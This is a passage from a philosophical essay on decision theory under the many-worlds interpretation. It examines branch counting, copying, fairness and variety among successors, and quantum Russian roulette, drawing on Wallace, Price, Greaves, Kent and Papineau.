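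These are good reasons to reject the simple count, but they don't rule out every measure that is sensitive to branching. Mandolesi suggests averaging the number of branches over a range of reasonable ways of dividing the world, or counting only the more stable histories. He also suggests that Anna might not need a number if the *ratio* between two sets of branches stayed roughly the same however finely she divided them. After all, one mountain range can have more peaks than another even if nobody can say exactly how many either has. He adds that branching could still matter even if nobody has proved that it does.

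That seems right, and it weakens Wallace's claim that nobody could even approximate a concern for branch number. But Mandolesi doesn't develop any of these measures. If someone developed one and Anna used it to take averages, she would still disagree with the winner about the second measurement.

### Branches of equal amplitude

Saunders thinks the usual objection to counting branches proves too much, since it is odd to believe in a vast number of worlds while denying that it makes sense to speak of their number. He proposes a new way of counting, modelled on the work of the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who wanted to compare how many microscopic arrangements of a gas fit different large-scale descriptions. Infinitely many arrangements fit each description, so Boltzmann divided the space of arrangements into small cells of equal volume and counted the cells. The ratios between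 these counts do not depend on the volume chosen.

Saunders divides the quantum state into histories that all have the same small amplitude τ. Since the histories don't interfere, their squared amplitudes add up. If a result has weight w, it contains N histories, where

N × τ² ≈ w.

A result with a weight of 2/3 therefore contains twice as many histories as one with a weight of 1/3, for any value of τ. The ratios agree with the Born rule and change smoothly when the state does.

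Saunders has defended counting branches, but his way of counting removes the difficulty in Wallace's example. After the winner's second measurement, there are two rewarded branches with weights of 1/4 each and one unrewarded branch with a weight of 1/2. If we count in units of 1/4, the unrewarded branch counts as two. The reward is then in two of four branches, so the bet is still worth r/2, and somebody who counts this way has no reason to want the winner to measure again.

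*Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) objects that Saunders's rule follows neither from his own view of probability, which identifies it with frequencies across branches, nor from the core postulates of quantum mechanics. Saunders can reply that he didn't invent the method for this purpose, since Planck, Einstein and others used it to study radiation. That is a good answer to the charge that the rule is arbitrary physics, but it doesn't give Anna a reason to care about weight. Cutting a cheese into pieces of equal weight and counting them is a way of weighing it, and someone who doubted that weight mattered would ask why the pieces had to weigh the same.

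There is at least something special about squared amplitude, as Everett's proof about further branching already suggested. Lela (2026), in *The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight*, reaches a similar result from different assumptions. If a part with amplitude r divides into parts with amplitudes r₁ and r₂, then r² = r₁² + r₂². Suppose the measure is some function g of the amplitude, which Lela derives from further conditions. We then need

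g(√(r₁² + r₂²)) = g(r₁) + g(r₂),

and if g is never negative, the only solutions are multiples of r². A simple count gives every branch the value 1, and fails because 1 is not 1 + 1. But someone who wants more successors is looking for exactly the sort of quantity that grows when they divide. The theorem tells her which measure to use only if she has already given up that wish.

### Counting outcomes instead

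Price suggests another way to treat branches equally. His *outcome egalitarian* gives every outcome that occurs the same kind of consideration, without counting or weighing branches. Price rightly says that one can't refute this view by pointing out that the number of branches is undefined, because the view doesn't use that number. It also passes Wallace's test, since the outcomes are "reward" and "no reward" with or without the second measurement.

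But this view gives Anna very little basis for choosing between bets. If two bets both leave some successors with $100 and others with nothing, she has no reason to prefer the one in which $100 has more weight. Suppose there are three branches and the successor in only one of them gets $100. Paying a second successor $100 as well would make that successor better off and the others no worse off, but the list of outcomes would still be $100 and nothing. Anna would therefore be indifferent, which violates the second half of diachronic consistency.

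The faint branches that Mandolesi worried about make this worse, since any real act produces some in which Anna dies or becomes a king. If every outcome that occurs counts equally, all acts have nearly the same list of outcomes, and she can't choose between them. She could ignore outcomes with very little weight, but then weight would matter. Outcome egalitarianism works better as a challenge to the Born rule than as a replacement for it. Price doesn't offer it as a complete policy, and he takes seriously the possibility that nothing makes one policy more rational than another in a branching world.

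### Copies can be counted

Unlike branches, copies come in definite numbers, so Wallace's argument that there is no number to care about does not apply to copies. His argument that nobody could act on the preference does not apply either, because copying happens only when someone runs the machine, and Anna can decide how often to run it.

Without these arguments, little supports a version of branching indifference for copies. We don't call a couple irrational for wanting two children rather than one, or one rather than two. It is hard to see why Anna must be indifferent to whether one or two people continue her life, even if both would be equally happy.

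The Sum Rule is also more reasonable for copying than for branching. Branching gives every successor her own chocolate, but the machine copies only Anna, so she has to buy a second chocolate for the second copy. Her successors also don't multiply while she waits unless someone keeps using the machine, so she can add up their pleasures without postponing everything forever.

Anna needs more information than the usual axioms provide. The traveller choosing between Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff had utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1, but we could equally well have written −5, −2 and −1. The choice of scale makes no difference if the number of travellers is fixed. Suppose, though, that Anna can send either one successor to Cardiff or two to Bangkok. On the first scale, the totals are 1 and 1.5, so she prefers Bangkok. On the second, they are −1 and −4, so she prefers Cardiff. To add up utilities for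 different numbers of copies, she has to decide what counts as zero, which means deciding when an extra life is worth creating. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't determine the zero point unless her preferences include choices about how many copies there will be.

### The copied lottery winner

*The Anthropic Trilemma*, a 2009 LessWrong post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes how copying yourself might seem to raise your chance of winning a lottery. Suppose Anna has a ticket with one chance in a million. If it wins, a machine will turn her into a million identical people, who wake and see that they have won. If it loses, she wakes alone. Suppose she weights each result by the expected number of successors who would see it. That number is 1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 1 for winning and 0.999999 for losing, so about half the weight falls on winning. In Yudkowsky's version, the odds are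 a billion to one and there are a trillion copies, so about 99.9% of the weight falls on winning.

The draw is over before the machine starts, so copying can't change which ticket wins. It can at most change how much Anna should care about winning, or how confident her successors should be that she won before they open their eyes. The second question came up earlier in the Sleeping Beauty problem. To examine the first, suppose that losing is worth 0 and winning is worth 1, but that being copied reduces the value of winning to 0.9 for each copy. The winner learns the result before the machine starts and can cancel the copying.

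| | Value to Anna before the draw, no copying | Value to Anna before the draw, copying | Value to the winner, no copying | Value to the winner, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over copies | 0.000001 | 0.9 | 1 | 900,000 |
| Average over copies | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Rescaled weights | 0.000001 | about 0.45 | 1 | 0.9 |

If Anna adds up the value of the copies in each possible result, both she and the winner want the copying. If she averages over the copies and then uses the ordinary chances, both want to cancel it. But if she uses the rescaled weights instead, she wants the copying before the draw and the winner cancels it, so she would pay beforehand to have someone lock the controls.

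Wallace's exception for copying doesn't cover this conflict, because it applies to conflict with a copy who has become a separate person, and nobody has been copied yet. The winner is still Anna, after some good news. So Wallace's objection to branch-counting by averages also applies to copies if their number depends on an uncertain event and Anna lets that number change the event's weight, but it doesn't apply to someone who simply wants more happy copies and says so both before and after the draw.

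In Yudkowsky's story, the copies merge back into one person after ten seconds. Anna then has one successor whether the ticket won or lost, and the rescaled weight on winning falls back to one in a million. If these weights were Anna's expectations, she would give herself an even chance of winning but almost no chance of still being a winner a minute later, although no winner ever becomes a loser. Yudkowsky considers accepting this, along with other responses, and finds them all uncomfortable.

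The case is much less puzzling if the numbers measure how much enjoyment there is. A million people each enjoy ten seconds of delight, about 116 days in total, and then one person goes on enjoying it. Since this has only a one-in-a-million chance of happening, the machine adds an expected ten seconds of someone's pleasure. It does not make Anna more likely to win the lottery.

### Whether an identical copy adds anything

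Even those ten seconds are open to doubt, because the million copies have exactly the same experience. Perhaps a million identical experiences are just one experience, or perhaps there are a million but they are no better than one.

In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), Bostrom argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, even though nobody could tell them apart from the inside. One of his reasons is that if the universe is large enough, every experience a human could have probably occurs somewhere already. If identical experiences counted as one, nothing we did could affect which experiences exist, and curing a headache would not reduce the amount of pain in the universe. This is a strong reason to count identical experiences separately if the universe is that large. In a small universe, the case for counting them separately has to rest on something simpler, such as the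 thought that a person in pain doesn't stop suffering because someone elsewhere is suffering in the same way.

Bostrom also argues that the number of identical experiences need not be a whole number. If a computer runs a mind on unreliable or partly duplicated components, there may be no sharp point at which one experience becomes two, and he thinks the number can be a fraction between them. Copies with their own bodies are easy to count, but counting minds on computers may raise some of the same problems as counting branches.

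Dai raised the second possibility in a 2009 post, *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. He imagines that we live in a simulation, with a hundred computers each running an identical copy in sync. The owners, short of money, can either keep one computer and shut down the rest, or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all hundred and a 99% chance of losing them all. Either way, the expected number of running copies is one, so someone who adds up the copies is indifferent. Dai prefers to keep one for certain, and thinks most people would too, because extra identical copies seem to add little.

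This preference violates none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Let v(n) be the value of having n copies, with v(0) = 0. Dai prefers the single computer if v(1) is greater than v(100)/100, which means only that a hundred copies are less than a hundred times as good as one. The outcomes are global, and Independence applies to them as usual. He gives up the idea that each copy adds a fixed amount of value.

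The gamble is a poor test of what an extra copy is worth, however, because it also carries a 99% risk that nobody in the simulation survives. A better test is to suppose that one copy is safe and ask what we would give up to keep a second. If both are happy, we may feel that the second adds little. That is harder to believe if both are in agony and we can stop only one copy's pain. Someone who thinks that stopping it would be worthwhile, but that a second happy copy is worthless, needs to explain the difference.

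A person who gives no value to the second copy also faces a sudden jump in value. Suppose she thinks that two happy people with different experiences are worth twice as much as one, but that two with identical experiences are worth no more than one. If one copy then notices a scratch on the wall that the other's room doesn't have, the value of their lives doubles. Saunders objected to a similar jump in the simple count of branches. Wallace's defence of continuity also applies here, because no real agent could tell whether two brains matched exactly, so she could never be sure which value to use. She could avoid the jump by letting the second copy's value grow as the copies' lives diverge, so that the two count for little more than one person after a minute apart and for nearly two after a year.

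## Fairness and variety among successors

If Anna values two copies more when their lives differ, part of what she values is a relation between the lives, not just the sum of their separate values. Two preferences of this kind come up repeatedly in the debate about the Everett interpretation. Someone who prefers fairness wants no successor to prosper at another's expense, and someone who prefers variety thinks it better for successors to live in different ways.

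### A leg from the other ward

Price illustrates the preference for fairness with a story he calls "Legless at Bondi". A shark at Bondi Beach bites off a swimmer's right leg. Surgeons at the hospital's cloning clinic offer to make a mirror-image copy of his left leg and attach it in place of the right. He might lose his left leg or die under the anaesthetic, but agreeing seems sensible if these risks are small.

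On the way to the clinic, he learns that the surgeons copy whole bodies, not single legs. They will make a mirror-image twin of him, with a right leg but no left one, and transplant the twin's leg onto him. He will leave with two legs, and the twin will wake in another ward with none. When the twin complains, someone will show him the form on which "he" accepted this risk.

The swimmer is now much less willing. Being certain that he will be the one with the legs doesn't help, and hearing that the other ward is in a branch with very little weight doesn't seem to help either. Price explains the change by what he calls the Credence-Existence Link. Before an ordinary operation, the swimmer hardly worries about the legless man he might become, because he is confident that no such man will exist, but he can't be confident that the twin won't exist.

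The story is harder to transfer to branches than Price suggests, because no surgeon can carry a leg from one branch to another. The clinic is repellent partly because the surgeons cut up one man to mend another. Price compares this to pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway tram and save the passengers, which most people think is wrong even though more people survive. In a version that respects the physics, an operation might restore the swimmer's right leg in branches with a total weight of 0.999, but cause him to lose the left one in the rest. The unlucky successors lose a leg, but nobody takes it to give to someone else.

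However, this is the operation he agreed to at the start, as a believer in the Everett interpretation would describe it. He can still agree to it if he objects only to using one person for the good of another. But if he objects to any successor's losing out so that the rest can gain, he has to refuse it, along with everyday risks such as crossing a road, because on the Everett interpretation some of his successors lose out there too.

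Refusing need not violate any axiom. Wallace replies to Price that an agent with such concerns can lower the utility of bad outcomes and then follow the Born rule as before. Let one leg have a utility of 0, two legs 1 and no legs −L. If the operation fails with weight w, it is worth (1 − w) − wL. At w = 0.001, the swimmer should agree as long as L is below 999. Suppose he first sets L at 100, then raises it to 5,000 when he becomes convinced that the legless man will certainly exist. He now refuses, because the operation is worth 0.999 − 5, or about −4. Wallace thinks his theory allows people to change their utilities like this, though he isn't inclined to do it himself.

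But this swimmer would agree if the weight of failure were 0.0001, whereas Price says his discomfort doesn't depend on the weight. Someone who refuses at every weight above zero violates Continuity, and that attitude has its own problems.

### Preferences about the whole pattern

The story rests on a general argument that if all the branches are real, so is the pattern they make up, and people can have preferences about anything real. In Price's words, "Where goes ontology, there goes possible preference." The Born rule is one way of ranking whole patterns, by a weighted average of what happens in their branches, but someone may rank them another way. In Price's view, people must act on their preferences to be rational, but no particular preferences are rationally required. It would be irrational for someone who ranks patterns differently to follow the Born rule, because she would end up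 with a pattern she likes less.

Price adds that Wallace cannot easily ignore preferences about whole patterns, because his own proof requires agents to be indifferent between acts that lead to the same total state.

Greaves had considered such preferences a few years earlier, and credits part of the thought to Adam Elga. Ordinary decision theory lets people want very strange things, so an Everettian would seem free to rank patterns of branches however she likes. Greaves agrees that any such ranking would be internally consistent, but answers that a pattern of branches corresponds to a gamble, not to a prize. The ordinary theory lets someone prefer any prize to any other, but Independence and the other axioms restrict how she may rank gambles on those prizes. Greaves thinks we may restrict the ranking of patterns in the same way, as long as the axioms and the advice they lead to seem reasonable.

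Price denies that the cases are parallel. In a world with one future, he says, a preference about a whole gamble can only be about the one outcome that occurs and our uncertainty about it. He acknowledges that someone who thinks chances are real features of the world might care about them directly. He answers that nobody has to believe in such chances, whereas an Everettian has to believe in the branches, which contain people, and nearly everyone already cares about people.

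I think the comparison with chance helps Price more than he allows. Bradley and Stefánsson argued that a rational agent may care about chances for their own sake, and the mother who tossed a coin cared about a chance that was not realized. If that is rational, it is hard to see why it would be irrational for Anna to care about the fortunes of people who will actually exist. The mother's case casts doubt on the axioms that restrict preferences between gambles, so Greaves can't apply them to patterns without further argument.

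Some axioms still constrain Anna's preferences under this argument. Whole patterns are global outcomes, so her ranking of them should be transitive, and Independence applies to any ordinary uncertainty about which pattern she will get. But Price has shown that she may rank the patterns themselves by something other than an average.

### Seven children and a will

Price uses an example about inheritance to answer people who say the axioms are so plausible that any other ranking must be unreasonable. A parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second will leaves six children better off and none worse off, but many people would still say it is worse because it is unjust.

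Assigning different utilities to particular sums can't explain this preference, because the second will is better on any scale that ranks more money higher. If we replace the children with seven successors in branches of equal weight, the preference for equal shares violates the second half of diachronic consistency, because six successors would each rather have the extra $100 and the seventh is no worse off in her own branch.

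The judgment probably does not hold when successors replace the children. The parent has singled out one child to receive less, and the child will know it whenever the family meets. Adrian Kent also compares successors to children in *One world versus many*, and mentions that parents think about how their children get on with one another. Anna's seven successors are in different branches and will never meet, and she hasn't slighted any of them. If only one outcome were going to occur, the offer would be $1,000 for certain and a six-in-seven chance of another $100, and nobody would refuse that as unjust.

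The example also fits badly with two principles that Price suggests for choosing among branches. One is to set a minimum and not knowingly let any successor fall below it for the sake of modest gains to others. The other is that unequal good luck is much less objectionable than unequal bad luck. The second will leaves nobody with less than $1,000, and its only inequality is that six children are luckier than they might have been. By these principles, Anna should accept the bet that corresponds to the second will. Price offers the principles only as illustrations and doubts that a definitive list is possible.

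Kent draws a more cautious conclusion from the comparison with families. Some parents divide an estate equally and others divide it by need, and people generally care more about near descendants than distant ones without following any formula. He thinks nobody would seriously claim that only one of these approaches is rational, and he sees no reason to expect a single rule for looking after successors either.

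### "All of them are me"

Greaves replied to the comparison with children in Brown's *Panel Discussion (Many Worlds @50)* (2007), and Price reports her reply. Branching affects many people, as dividing an estate does, but everyone affected is the person choosing, as in an ordinary gamble. Greaves thinks the resemblance to a gamble is the one that matters. For example, a woman may take risks with her own savings that she shouldn't take with her children's.

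Price thinks it makes no difference whether the chooser will be one of the people affected. He imagines arranging things to benefit a group of children, believing he won't live to see the result, and then learning that he will be reincarnated as one of them. If he will still care about all the children once reincarnated, he has no reason to change his plan. He also has no reason to change it if he will care only about the child he has become, since he already knew there would be a child with those concerns. He could decide to care only about that child from now on, but no principle of rationality requires him to.

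That shows that Anna need not regard the choice as a gamble with her own future. It doesn't explain why people have more freedom with their own lives than with other people's. There seem to be at least two reasons for this. One is that a person who bears a burden usually benefits from it, as someone who endures the dentist's drill later has healthy teeth. This reason doesn't apply to branches, since a successor who loses a leg gets no use from the others' legs.

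The other reason is consent, and it carries over better. The legless twin remembers signing the form, and he continues the man who signed it as fully as his twin does. If Anna accepts an unequal bet, her poorer successor can't complain that a stranger used her. But this shows only that Anna *may* accept the bet. Greaves would need to show that she must not care about the inequality, and a person can be entitled to make a sacrifice without having to think it worthwhile.

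### A taste for equality, with and without a breach

Many preferences that look like a concern for equality don't violate any axiom. Finkelstein describes an egalitarian choosing between two games, each with two equally weighted branches. Game A pays $2 on one branch and $3 on the other, and game B pays $1 and $4. Both pay $2.50 on average, but the egalitarian prefers A.

Anyone for whom an extra dollar matters less the more she has would also prefer A. If the utility of money is its square root, for example, A is worth ½ × (1.41 + 1.73) = 1.57 and B is worth ½ × (1 + 2) = 1.5. This person follows the Born rule and has no views about equality. To exclude this explanation, Finkelstein stipulates that the value of x dollars to his egalitarian is x.

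The meaning of this stipulation isn't obvious. In decision theory, as Wallace explains, calling one reward twice as valuable as another just means that a 50% chance of the first is as good as the second for certain. If branch weights replace chances, then saying that each dollar has the same value means that the agent is indifferent between A and B. Finkelstein must mean another kind of value, perhaps the good that a dollar does for the successor who receives it. His egalitarian could then believe that a dollar does as much good for a rich successor as for a poor one, and still prefer that the poor one get it.

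Even that need not violate an axiom. She might give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, regardless of who else exists or how well off they are. We could then represent her concern by adding up square roots, and her successors would agree with her because they would judge their own futures the same way. The conflict between Finkelstein's egalitarian and the immediate successors arises only if the agent minds the *gap* between two lives, and would therefore rather one of them didn't gain an extra dollar.

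The egalitarian might instead use equality only to break ties. Finkelstein commits his egalitarian to preferring the smaller gap when the averages are equal, and leaves other cases open. Raising the $4 in game B to $4.02 makes its average $2.51, so if she always puts the average first, she switches to B. Any addition, however tiny, would reverse her strict preference for A in the same way, so she violates Continuity.

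A clear violation of the sure-thing principle requires a ranking in which a successor's importance depends on how the others are doing. Suppose Anna will have three successors in branches of equal weight. She counts the well-being of the worst-off successor three times, the middle one twice and the best-off once.

| | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 | Anna's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3×4 + 2×4 + 1×4 = 24 |
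| g | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3×2 + 2×4 + 1×8 = 22 |
| f′ | 4 | 4 | 10 | 3×4 + 2×4 + 1×10 = 30 |
| g′ | 2 | 8 | 10 | 3×2 + 2×8 + 1×10 = 32 |

Anna prefers f to g and g′ to f′. But f and g have the same outcome in branch 3, as do f′ and g′, and the two pairs differ only in what that outcome is. If the branches count as states, she has violated the sure-thing principle. Diminishing utility can't explain her preferences this time, because the first requires 2u(4) to be greater than u(2) + u(8) and the second requires it to be smaller.

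The reversal occurs because the second successor's rank changes. In both pairs, moving from the first option to the second lowers the worst-off successor from 4 to 2, which reduces Anna's total by 6. It also raises the second successor from 4 to 8. This gain of 4 counts once when the third successor has 4, because the second successor becomes the best-off, but it counts twice when the third has 10, because the second successor is then in the middle.

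This also shows that Wallace's reply to Price is incomplete. He argues that any natural way of making a rule based on distributive justice precise would either violate Continuity or yield the Born rule with unusual utilities. Anna's rule satisfies Continuity, because small changes in the amounts change her totals only slightly, and no choice of utilities makes the Born rule reproduce her ranking. She also never turns down an option that is better for some successors and worse for none, so she would leave $1,100 to the six children.

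Anna violates diachronic consistency if her successors consider only their own branches. Suppose branches 1 and 2 have not yet separated, and the successor who is about to divide into them must choose between giving them 4 each and giving them 2 and 8. This successor has no reason to let her choice depend on what happens in branch 3. But Anna wants her to choose the equal amounts if the third successor has 4 and the unequal amounts if the third has 10, so she and Anna must disagree in at least one of these cases.

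Lara Buchak's theory of risk allows a similar ranking for ordinary gambles. A critic of Buchak can say that the outcome in the third column doesn't matter if it never occurs, but a critic of Anna would have to say that the third successor's good fortune doesn't matter to the other two, which an egalitarian denies.

### The student who wants both subjects

A preference for variety can conflict with the axioms even when no successor does badly. Wallace discusses an example that Elga suggested in a 2004 seminar. A student likes both physics and history but prefers physics, and she would regret giving up either. If the world branches, she can avoid this by using a quantum measurement to send one successor to each department. She prefers this to having all her successors study physics.

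Suppose she values physics for everyone at 10, history for everyone at 8, and an equal division at 12. No weighted average of 10 and 8 can be 12. If the weights count as probabilities, her preferences also violate Independence, as Anna's wish for duets did. Unlike in Anna's case, the two students will never be able to communicate.

Wallace presents the student with a dilemma. The successor who is studying history could change to physics without harming the successor who is already studying physics. If she would rather change, the student disagrees with her own successor and violates diachronic consistency.

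If the successor would rather stay, then history must be worth more to her than physics would be if she defied the measurement. "History as one of two" is a different reward from plain history. We could give it a utility of 11, give "physics as one of two" 13, and leave plain physics at 10. The equal division is then worth ½ × 11 + ½ × 13 = 12, as the student said, and the successor stays in the history department because 11 is more than 10. With these utilities, the student's preferences have followed the Born rule throughout.

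Wallace points out that the same thing can happen with an ordinary coin. A student who slightly prefers physics may still toss a coin because she finds it comforting not to make the decision herself. "History after a coin toss" is then worth more to her than physics. The finer description seems to pass Broome's test, since a reasonable person can care about the difference.

### Rewards that nobody can observe

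However, the two students are in different positions. The one who tossed a coin keeps the memory of the toss and her relief at not having to decide. For Elga's student, "history as one of two" depends on what happens in a branch that her successor can't observe.

To separate the two, suppose the experimenter secretly arranges for every successor to study physics, while each believes that another successor is studying history, as the student had planned. Each branch is then like the physics branch in the honest arrangement. If the reward lies within a branch, every successor receives "physics as one of two", which is worth 13, so the student should prefer this fraud to the honest arrangement, which is worth 12.

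If she only wants to avoid regret, perhaps she should. Her successors would all be studying the subject she likes more, and none of them would feel that she had missed anything. But if she wants both subjects to actually be studied, she will value the fraud at 10, like any other future in which everyone studies physics. Elga's example, as Wallace tells it, is compatible with both motives, but only the second is a preference about the whole set of successors.

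For a student with the second motive, the new description doesn't fit Wallace's theory. Wallace's rewards are sets of states of a single branch. "Physics while another successor studies history" isn't such a set, because the same state of the physics branch can occur with or without a historian in another branch. The new rewards also violate his axiom of reward availability. No act can give all her successors "history while another successor studies physics", because then none of them would be studying physics. The same problem arose for the mother with Savage's constant acts.

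So the student can avoid violating Wallace's axioms about preference only by describing rewards in a way that his axioms about available acts rule out. His theorem then doesn't apply to her, so we can't use it to conclude that she follows the Born rule.

Wallace accepts that this sort of re-description has a limit. He writes that decision theory "couldn't get off the ground" if the value of every outcome depended sensitively on how it came about. To infer probabilities from bets, we must be able to offer the same prize on different results, and we couldn't do that if moving a prize from one result to another made it a different prize. He adds that the problem isn't peculiar to quantum mechanics, and the mother's case shows that he is right.

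The admission does less damage to the student than one might expect. She wants variety in degrees, but she may have no such wish about money. If she values money in each branch separately, we can find out from her bets in dollars that she gives the two results equal weight. Having measured the weights in this way, we can ask how she ranks different divisions between physics and history. If physics has weight w, her ranking might follow the formula

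8 + 2w + 12w(1 − w).

This gives 10 when everyone studies physics, 8 when everyone studies history and 12 for an equal division, as before. It is highest when w is 7/12, so she would like slightly more than half the weight to go to the subject she prefers. Her preferences are definite and depend on the Born weights, but they don't follow the Born rule.

The student's wish for variety among her successors can guide her choice only if she cares how much weight each subject gets. Even if she simply enrols in physics, freak branches will give her a few successors who end up studying history. So if she wanted only *at least one* successor to study each subject, she would get this whatever she did.

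### The beggar who would be king

Kent would accept the first half of Wallace's dilemma. He says he can now think it good for the world's future to include one successor of his who is a king and another who is a beggar, while knowing that the beggar would try to become a king if he could. The beggar would care more about his own misery than about the satisfaction of knowing that there was variety. Kent sees nothing irrational in his present view differing from the beggar's.

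Wallace makes an exception for copying, where he accepts that it isn't irrational to force a copy to do a disagreeable task. Kent replies that the task might be to ensure variety among one's successors. He can't see why this should become irrational when the successors are in branches and will never interact. He also suggests using branches for political compromise, so that society develops one way in some branches and another way in others.

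Wallace's worry about widespread conflict with successors seems a weak objection to a single decision about a degree. The student can foresee the conflict and apply to a college that doesn't teach physics. Kent adds that people's values change over the years in ways they can't predict, often because of their own earlier decisions, so real agents satisfy diachronic consistency only roughly and in the short term.

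That comparison is less convincing, because the student's case involves no unpredictable change. Her successor in the history department prefers physics, just as the student always did. But the successor no longer wants both subjects to be studied, and it isn't clear why she should lose that wish. She has learned which department she is in, but she always knew that someone would be in it. If she still wants what she wanted before the measurement, she has a reason to stay, and the conflict disappears without any new reward. As in the median example, though, this requires her to care about other branches, which Wallace's framework rules out.

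The beggar has a better excuse for changing his mind because, unlike the historian, he is suffering. Variety and fairness also conflict in Kent's example. The most varied set of lives may include some very bad ones, while an egalitarian would prefer two comfortable commoners. The student doesn't have to choose between variety and fairness, because both of her successors will enjoy their lives.

With copies, she could also check whether she was getting the variety she wanted. The copy who studies history can call the one who studies physics, and if that copy has left physics for history, the first can switch to physics.

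## Caring only about the best-off or surviving successor

The student and the egalitarian both take all their successors into account. Other agents in this debate consider only the successors who are still alive, or only the best-off one, and it isn't always clear whether they are making a mistake or just being callous.

### Quantum Russian roulette

In a 1986 book, the physicist Euan Squires described a hypothetical game in which a quantum measurement decides whether the player lives or instantly dies. On the Everett interpretation, the player will be alive in some branches, whatever the odds. Nobody can experience being dead, so Squires observed that the player should always expect to survive. An agent who cared only about the branches in which he survives would think he had nothing to lose by playing. Price describes this attitude as trading "quantity" for "quality".

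In *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?*, a 2001 lecture published in 2004, David Lewis argued that believers in the Everett interpretation should never expect to die. Papineau suggests in *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat* that Lewis reached this conclusion because he took the rule connecting weights with expectations to cover only what people will experience.

Lewis found the conclusion horrifying. Most things that can kill a person can also injure him, and the argument rules out only the expectation of death. Suppose a danger leaves someone unharmed with weight 0.01, badly injured with weight 0.09 and dead with weight 0.9. If he ignores death, he should expect to be injured nine times as strongly as he expects to be unharmed. After three such dangers, only a thousandth of the surviving weight belongs to successors who were unharmed every time. *Why We Shouldn’t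 Pity Schrödinger’s Kitty* (2019) sums up Lewis's warning: immortality of this kind would leave people crippled, lonely, mentally infirm and deathly ill. According to Papineau, Lewis thought this was a reason to wish the interpretation were false, which is different from a reason to believe it is false.

The argument gives nobody a reason to take such a risk, even if the Everett interpretation is true. Apart from any prize, the survivors of Squires's game are no better off than if they hadn't played, and the player loses his future in the branches where he dies. In the branches that carry most of the weight, the people who love him lose him too. The philosopher Peter Lewis, who defended the survivor's reasoning in 2000, had to stipulate that the agent doesn't care about anyone who would mourn him.

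### Why death still counts

Papineau compares two rules. Under the first, an agent weighs only the good and bad results of a choice that his successors will experience, while under the second he weighs all its good and bad results, whether or not a successor is there to experience them. Only the first rule could recommend playing the game, so the game's defenders need a reason to prefer that rule, and Papineau can't find one.

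People who care only about their surviving successors might say that only experiences have value, so a branch without any is neither good nor bad. But a person can care what happens to his garden after his death. And even if only experiences matter, a future without the good experiences he could have had is worse than a future with them. By the same reasoning, people with only one future should ignore the risk of death, since they won't experience being dead either.

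Another defence is that Peter Lewis's agent uses the wrong probability. A survivor can be certain that he survived once the danger has passed, but Lewis's agent adopts this certainty beforehand, a mistake Papineau calls "premature renormalization". If survival has a weight of one half, the agent should use one half when he decides, even though his only living successor will later use 1. *Is Quantum Suicide Painless?* (2004) likewise holds that the game only appears to break the Principal Principle, because some of the terms that create this appearance have no clear meaning in quantum mechanics.

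Papineau admits one exception. If branches existed only where minds experienced them, there would be no branch in which the agent was dead. But most versions of the Everett interpretation, including the one based on decoherence, don't make branches depend on minds.

O'Brien (2025) defends the survivor's point of view in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*. He objects that Papineau assumes objective probabilities, whereas an Everettian has only weights and must still explain how they should guide anyone. That is true, but the agent already lets weights guide him in every other bet, so he needs a reason to stop when one outcome is his death.

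O'Brien's reason is that "What should I expect?" can be a conditional question, about what a successor will experience *if* there is one. He compares it to asking what sort of home one could give a child. A person answering that question ignores the futures in which she has no child. But the comparison seems to count against him. Knowing what home a child would have doesn't settle whether to have one, because she must also consider the childless futures to decide that. Similarly, someone deciding whether to risk his life has to consider the futures in which he is dead.

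### The average over survivors

The survivor-only rule also leads an agent into conflict with himself. Suppose he values each option by its average over the branches in which he survives. Option A is worth 10 to him in branches with a total weight of 0.1, and he dies in the rest. Option B is worth 9 for certain. He prefers A because its average over the branches he survives is 10.

Now mix each option in equal parts with a branch in which he lives and gets something worth 0.

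| | On its own | Mixed half and half with a branch worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | (0.05 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) / 0.55 ≈ 0.91 |
| A certain 9 | 9 | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5 |

His preference reverses, which violates Independence. In the mixture, he survives in only a small part of A's half, so the branch worth 0 makes up ten elevenths of the surviving weight and lowers the average.

Suppose the world first divides into the two halves, and the successor in one of them then chooses between A and the certain 9. If he considers only the branches ahead of him, he chooses A. His predecessor wants him to take the 9, and would pay to have A removed. This violates diachronic consistency. O'Brien suggests that the axiom has no clear application to deadly choices because the dead have no preferences. Even if that is right, it doesn't help here, because the predecessor and the successor are both alive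 when they have the conflicting preferences.

The averaging causes this trouble, not the agent's lack of interest in branches without experiences. If he counted death as 0 and didn't divide by the surviving weight, A would be worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the alternative 9. After mixing, they would be worth 0.5 and 4.5. He would choose the alternative both times. So even an agent who values only his successors' experiences has reason to avoid A, because A gives him less of what he values.

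Dividing by the surviving weight has other strange results. If two successors have equal weight and good lives worth 10 and 9, the average is 9.5, and it would rise to 10 if the second successor died. Under this rule, losing a good life is an improvement whenever the other lives are even slightly better. A also scores 10 however little weight the survivors have, but has no score if there are no survivors, because there is nothing to average.

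### Whether a finer description helps

We could try to remove the violation by giving death a utility, d. The agent prefers A on its own only if 0.1 × 10 + 0.9d is greater than 9, which means d must be above about 8.9. He prefers the certain 9 in the mixture only if d is below that same figure, so no utility for death fits both preferences.

A more elaborate repair makes the sums come out right by counting each death as a different outcome depending on how the survivors fare. "Dying while the survivors average 10" would be worth 10, and "dying while the survivors average 0.91" would be worth 0.91. But no act could give the first outcome to all his successors, since there would be no survivors. The description also seems to fail Broome's test. The mother could explain why it matters whether Benjamin won fairly, but it is much harder to explain why a man's death should be nearly as good as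 a long happy life just because someone he will never meet is doing well.

O'Brien would avoid both repairs, because he thinks the agent should leave his deaths out of the calculation rather than assign them a utility. The mixture with A then contains only survivors, 1/11 of them with 10 and 10/11 with 0, while the other mixture is still half 9 and half 0. The mixtures no longer combine the two options with the 0 in the same proportions, so Independence doesn't apply. But the agent and his successor still disagree about A, however we describe the lotteries.

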